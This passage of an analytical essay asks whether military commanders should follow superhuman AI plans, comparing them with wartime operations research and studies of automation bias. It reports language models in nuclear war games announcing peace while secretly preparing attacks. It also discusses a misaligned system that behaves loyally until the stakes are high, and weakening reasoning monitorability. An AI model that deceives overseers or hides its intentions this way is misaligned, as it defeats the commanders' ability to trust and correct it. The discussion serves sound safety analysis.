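However, these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean better judgement. The participants were also poor at the task, which gave them good reason to listen to almost any adviser. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

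In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, about 18 per cent of the public switched to the wrong answer, compared with 8 per cent of the cadets.

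The cadets' training may have helped, but there are other possible reasons for the gap. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. Another possible reason is that the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. This is doubtful, because the count of rejections seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and the design gave them AI advice in four-ninths of these, or about 524 rounds. The study counts 516, which is nearly all of them. Going by the cadets' practice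 scores, they probably already had the right answer in most of the 229 rounds counted as rejections.

More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. If officers pay attention to how well a system has done in tests, giving them the results can at least help them decide whether to follow its advice.

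The advice was right only half the time, so none of these participants had an adviser better than themselves. People may check a better machine's advice less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate machine can reduce the total number of mistakes even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half of the errors, which leaves mistakes in 5 per cent of cases. Another is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but its users trust it and catch only a tenth of the errors, which leaves mistakes in 1.8 per cent. The second machine is the better choice, but its users provide almost no protection if it starts to fail more often.

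Surveys suggest that soldiers are interested in AI but wary of it. The cadets were more likely than the public to call AI exciting and see benefits in it, but also to worry about its dangers. The public agreed, by a margin of 27 percentage points, that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed by a margin of about 7. Kahn and colleagues summarise other surveys of American cadets and officers, by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, similarly, saying that respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how the forces should use and supervise it. Officers' survey answers may be a poor guide to what they would do with a system that had been right for months.

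An officer's caution may also matter less than the rules he works under. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to check each target Lavender suggested. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results depended on how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If a commander accepts too much, a careful operator can follow the procedure exactly and still approve bad targets.

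### Language models in war games

Researchers have also put language models in the commander's place. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies of the models then available. Rivera and colleagues found that several models escalated simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were markedly more aggressive than the experts and were easily influenced by how the scenario was worded.

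Payne tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in a series of crises, for a total of 21 games. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

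No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. They sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. A few games ended in strategic nuclear strikes. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down.

The results also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Excluding games against itself, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The numbers are small, but Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Anyone who chose a model by its record in one kind of crisis would have chosen the wrong model for the other kind.

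The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning during the tournament, roughly three times as much as the surviving record of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. A commander could not have read all these explanations in time, and they may not have been the real causes of the moves. Payne required each model to explain any mismatch between its forecast and its action, which makes some inconsistencies easier to spot.

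It is hard to tell from these games whether the models gave good advice, because they played only against each other, and winning meant gaining the upper hand in an invented crisis, sometimes with consequences that no real government would accept. Later work such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) aims to test models' tendencies across a wider range of nuclear decisions, including arms control. But while people can retry a chess move or run a proof through a checker, they have no comparable way to find out whether a model's plan for a nuclear crisis would have worked.

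## Where the wartime cases resemble a superhuman AI plan

Wartime commanders could not replay a battle to find out whether their scientists had been right. They still had good grounds for following much of the advice, and a commander with a superhuman AI plan would have some of those grounds but not others. A crisis or an adviser's standing could also make officers likely to agree, but these were not good grounds for following the advice. Blackett's fame, for example, may have got him a hearing at the Admiralty for his advice on large convoys.

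Few writers on military AI seem to compare superhuman AI plans with wartime operations research, although several describe the problem. An article at War on the Rocks considers commanders who carry out an AI system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". Writers may use Go as a precedent. Addington Word's *Artificial intelligence ‘could be worth a thousand Napoleons’ to the military* (2020) considers how a headquarters would respond to a move as "other-worldly" as AlphaGo's. Others look to the Vietnam War. Teaching slides from the Naval Postgraduate School (2025) do cover both subjects, citing Blackett and Morse and Kimball on operations analysis before turning to AI.

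### Advice that officers could check

Much of the wartime advice was hard to think of but easy to check. According to HistoryNet, Blackett calculated on the back of an envelope how many U-boats Coastal Command should have been sighting, from the hours its aircraft flew and the time U-boats spent on the surface. The result was four times the number crews reported. Most boats were apparently seeing the aircraft first and diving. After weeks of looking for the reason, he found that many of the aircraft had black undersides, which suited night bombing but stood out against a grey daytime sky. A staff officer could have repeated the calculation in minutes and checked the paint by looking at the aircraft.

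An AI plan could contain points that the staff can check themselves. If it included a warning that two convoys would need the same tanker on the same day, the staff could confirm this from the schedule without trusting the system. The warning would be useful even if the system had not found the clash in the way it described. The argument about area and perimeter was similarly useful even though Blackett's team worked it out after it had the loss figures.

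How the system reached its plan matters more when the staff can check only part of the case for it. An adviser can mislead a commander with true statements by leaving out the one that counts against the plan, and written reasoning may not reveal the omission. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that the properties that let people oversee AI systems, partly by reading their reasoning, are weakening. Some plans may also have no short justification, because the system chose them by comparing the results of different combinations of thousands of interacting movements.

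The wartime analysts also argued from the services' own data. Officers knew how crews and convoy commodores wrote their reports, so they could object to a figure that looked wrong. This gave both sides the same evidence to argue about, although the figures could still be wrong. Airmen's own estimates of their aim, for example, were out by a factor of nearly three.

A military AI would probably use service records too, and the staff could check a sample of them. If 5 per cent of the records contained serious errors, a random sample of 60 would include at least one faulty record about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Sampling would not let the staff check what the system had learned in training. If it predicted that an enemy commander would respond to a feint by moving his reserves, for example, there might be no record behind that prediction to check.

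### Small changes with limited losses

Coastal Command also had very little to lose by following Williams, which made his advice reasonable to try. Up to May 1941 its aircraft had definitely sunk only about one U-boat a year. Even if shallow charges had never sunk anything, the command would have missed about one sinking in a year of using them, or about four if the probable sinkings of that period were real, plus some damaged boats.

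The advice changed one setting in an operation that officers otherwise understood. Aircraft flew the same patrols and made the same approach, so if results got worse, the staff would know to check that setting. An AI's campaign plan could move every ship and aircraft at once, and the commander could not work out his greatest possible loss from one weapon's past results.

The depth setting and the size of convoys were easy to change back, but doing so would not have recovered the ships lost in a disastrous convoy of 100. A commander could limit this risk by trying part of an AI plan first, perhaps on one supply route. He could not do that with a nuclear strike or an attack on a neutral country.

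A force that relies on AI for long enough may also lose the ability to plan without it. If Maven let a force permanently cut a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20, the force would be unlikely to keep training the other 1,980, and after some years it might have nobody left who could do the work without the system.

Wartime commanders usually saw results within months, but an AI could produce plans much faster than their results appeared. If it revised its plan every day and the effects took three months to appear, the commander would act on about 90 versions before he could judge the first. The results of some plans might never be clear. If a plan is meant to deter an attack and no attack comes, the plan may have worked, or the enemy may never have intended to attack.

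### Whether the adviser wants the same thing

The analysts shared the aims of the officers they advised, such as sinking U-boats and bringing bombers home. They also worked in the same headquarters, so a scientist whose advice failed had to face the staff afterwards. This did not make them perfectly frank. If Dyson was right, Dickins kept unwelcome ideas from Harris. But Harris had little reason to fear that his scientists were secretly working towards some other end.

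A commander could not take this for granted with an AI. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A good record rules out ordinary incompetence much better than it rules out misalignment. If a system has produced 1,000 plans without a serious failure, its failure rate on plans of that kind is probably below about 0.3 per cent. But suppose there was a 1 per cent chance at the outset that the system would serve its commander in ordinary operations but work against him once enough was at stake. After 1,000 successful ordinary plans, that chance would still be 1 per cent, because a loyal system and a disloyal one would have the same record.

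Ruling out misalignment therefore requires other evidence, and companies have begun to publish some. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this partly on its experience with earlier models, on experiments in which it deliberately designed bad training processes, and on tests of the current models. It says it could be wrong if the models are better at acting covertly, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

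METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

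This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data and also found the catastrophic risk low, but it dealt with a different danger, AI speeding up AI research.

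Neither review concerned military planning, but the October finding weakens the case for trusting a superhuman planner. If today's models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, there is less reason for reassurance as they improve, and much less with a system that outplans every general. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, takes a similar view. It describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses strong worry about future ones.

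A commander would also have to answer for the plan himself. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, asks whether the operator, the commander or the developer is responsible when an unexplained recommendation proves wrong. It notes that under Australian military doctrine, leaders should be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. An officer who lost ships by following Williams's advice could have shown an inquiry the report and explained why it convinced him, whereas an officer who followed an unexplained AI plan could say only that the system had usually been right.

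RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that reliable performance is not enough for trust in military AI, and that forces must also change their organisation, command structures and culture. Those changes could settle who answers for a failure, but they would not give the commander more evidence that the plan was good.

### One recommendation in three versions

Suppose that in the summer of 1941 Coastal Command already had a depth-charge pistol that could fire at 25 feet, and an adviser recommended using it. The adviser might give Williams's reasons, offer only a forecast and a list of earlier successes, or include the setting without comment among hundreds of orders in a campaign plan. The recommendation is equally good in all three cases, but the commander can check very different things in each.

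| | With Williams's reasons | With a forecast and a record | As one step in a campaign plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | How many boats are visible when attacked, the lethal radius and the geometry | Whether earlier forecasts came true | Whether the plan is lawful and the forces can carry it out |
| During a trial | Sinkings, plus each step of the argument | Sinkings | Results of the whole plan, but little about this step |
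| If results disappoint | Which step of the argument failed | Whether the shortfall could be chance | Which of the plan's targets it missed |
| When to make an exception | Whenever the reasons do not apply | Unknown | Unknown |

Knowing Williams's reasons, the staff could count from the attack reports how many submarines were still visible or had only just dived. They could explode charges near an old hull to measure the lethal radius. *Aircraft versus submarine* (Körner, 2014) describes a typical attack as a race to reach the submarine before it submerges, and the RAF could have timed a British submarine diving.

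The staff could also work out when the advice would stop being right. Williams rated a boat near the surface about ten times as important a target as the others. If that means a correctly set charge was ten times as likely to sink it, and *f* is the share of attacks that catch a boat near the surface, the shallow setting sinks more boats as long as

10 × *f* > 1 × (1 − *f*)

This is true whenever *f* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Williams's figure was 40 per cent, so the advice would still have been right even with a large error in his count. If U-boats had started diving much earlier, the staff would have known to watch *f*.

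Crews who know the reasons can also make sensible exceptions. Coastal Command's later orders, as k9kiwi transcribes them, let a pilot attack a boat that threatened a convoy even if it was probably too deep to sink, because "a bad shaking up" might stop it from attacking. According to the same orders, the 600-pound bomb had a good chance of success if it exploded within 40 seconds of the boat submerging. The bomb took about 10 seconds to fall from 1,500 feet and explode, so a pilot at that height could work out that he had about 30 seconds to release it.

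If the adviser gave only a forecast that 10 to 20 per cent of attacks would sink the boat, the commander could check whether the adviser's earlier forecasts came before the results, whether anyone had left out the failures, and whether the forecasts concerned similar problems. Then he could run a trial of 40 attacks, which would take about four months at the average rate up to May 1941. He might decide to keep the new setting if at least three of the attacks sank a boat.

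If the true success rate was still 2 per cent, the setting would pass this test by luck about 5 per cent of the time. If it was 10 per cent, the setting would pass 78 per cent of the time. Crews achieved 7 per cent in late 1942, even with Torpex. At that rate, the setting would pass only 54 per cent of the time, so the commander would have nearly an even chance of abandoning good advice.

Joubert knew the reasons for setting depth charges to explode deep, and he could tell that they did not justify doing so far below a surfaced boat, even though he wrongly blamed the charge itself for his disappointing results.

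A trial of a depth-charge setting could mislead if the setting was one step in a larger plan. Suppose a shallow charge sinks 20 per cent of boats near the surface and no deeper boats, while a deep charge sinks 2 per cent of deeper boats and none near the surface. Only 5 per cent of attacks now catch a boat near the surface, but another step in the plan, sending out aircraft with searchlights, will raise that share to 50 per cent. A trial held now would favour the deep setting, which would sink a boat in 1.9 per cent of attacks, compared with 1 per cent for the shallow setting. Once the searchlights were in use, the shallow setting would succeed in 10 per cent of attacks and the deep setting in 1 per cent.

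If the commander tests the shallow setting before the searchlights arrive, shallow charges will sink boats in 1 per cent of attacks and deep charges in 1.9 per cent, so he will sensibly reject the change. But once the searchlights are in use, shallow charges will sink boats in 10 per cent of attacks and deep charges in 1 per cent. The shallow setting is better only with the searchlights, and he has no reason to connect the two.

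He could try the whole plan instead, but then he might not notice a bad order among the good ones. If one order lost 15 ships a month while the others saved 60, he would see a gain of 45 and probably leave the bad order in place. His best protection would be to demand forecasts of early results, such as the number of sightings in the second week, and to stop if they were badly wrong. That would limit the damage from a bad plan, but it would not tell him which order was at fault.

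### The case for acting without understanding

The wartime record gives a commander a strong reason to doubt his own sense that a plan is wrong. Experienced officers were confident that depth charges should be set to explode deep and that convoys should be small, and they were mistaken. If convoy size explained the whole difference in Blackett's loss rates, 14 of every 1,000 ships that sailed in the smaller convoys were lost unnecessarily, along with many of their crews. A commander who refuses a plan until he understands it accepts the losses of his present method in the meantime.

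A commander can also make a rational choice without knowing why a plan works. Suppose the plan will save 40 ships if it is right and lose 100 if it is wrong. Following it saves ships on average if the chance that it is right is above 100/140, or about 71 per cent. A system that has been right 95 per cent of the time seems to clear that threshold easily.

But the commander needs to know how often the system is right when his officers object, which may be much less often than it is right overall. Suppose it has made 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 were wrong. The officers objected to 100, including 30 of the wrong ones. The system was therefore right about 98 per cent of the time when they agreed with it and 70 per cent when they did not. Most of the officers' objections in this example were mistaken, but the commander should still refuse a plan they object to, though only by a narrow margin.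 If their objections had been no better than chance, they would have caught only five of the errors, and he should overrule them. He cannot work out which situation he is in from the famous wartime cases, because historians remember those cases for the officers' mistakes.

Officers may also be too slow to accept a machine's advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Participants tended to resist its advice, especially when many civilians might be harmed, and explanations made them less resistant. That was an improvement only if the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

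Supporters of the analogy can also point out that officers took a good deal on trust. Slessor probably did not rework the calculation behind the 100-foot spacing of depth charges. Commanders also rely on weather forecasts they could not produce themselves. But another scientist could have reworked the spacing calculation, and forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with the actual weather. An enemy would also change its behaviour to defeat a forecast, which the weather does not do.

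### Persuasion is not obedience

The main objection to the analogy is that the officers could follow the reasoning. The admirals accepted large convoys because Blackett's evidence persuaded them. The cases are therefore good precedents for letting evidence overrule experience, but very weak ones for obeying a plan that nobody can understand.

Historians can tell that the officers were wrong by examining the arguments and records, but a commander facing an unexplained plan cannot check it that way. His objection might be mistaken, like the Admiralty's fear of large convoys, or it might be sound, as the Naval Staff's objection to Cherwell's way of counting convoy losses was if Waters was right. Both groups of officers confidently disagreed with an eminent scientist.

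Someone who favours following the AI could reply that a long record of success is also evidence, and that a commander who accepts it has been persuaded and is not just obeying. That is fair for problems like those in the record. A force could also give a system far more tests than Blackett had, by having it plan thousands of past and invented operations and comparing its plans with those of human staffs.

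Such tests are least reliable against an enemy who does something new. Superhuman Go programs had excellent records until someone found a strange way to beat them. The convoy advice had a similar weakness, since U-boats might have fired from long range without trying to get past the escorts. But because Blackett's team had explained why large convoys were safer, the Navy could see that the argument depended on how U-boats attacked and watch for a change. An officer told only to sail 100 ships together would have had no reason to watch for one.

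*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns against relying too heavily on numbers in AI planning. It cites the "body count" that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, used in Vietnam. Counting enemy dead was a poor way to tell who was winning. The body count was easy to understand, so the example is a warning about choosing the wrong measure rather than about obeying an incomprehensible plan. Still, if a force judged an AI by a measure like that one, the system could outperform every human planner by that measure while the war went badly.

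The pace of war may leave little time for argument. The War on the Rocks article argues that the United States must let advanced AI shape command decisions, even strategic ones, to keep its advantage as operations become faster and more complex. If an enemy already uses such a system, refusing a good plan does more harm. But the enemy's speed does not make the plan more likely to be right, and it gives the commander less time to notice and stop a bad one. He could do some of the checking before a war, for example by recording how often the system proves right in exercises when his officers object.
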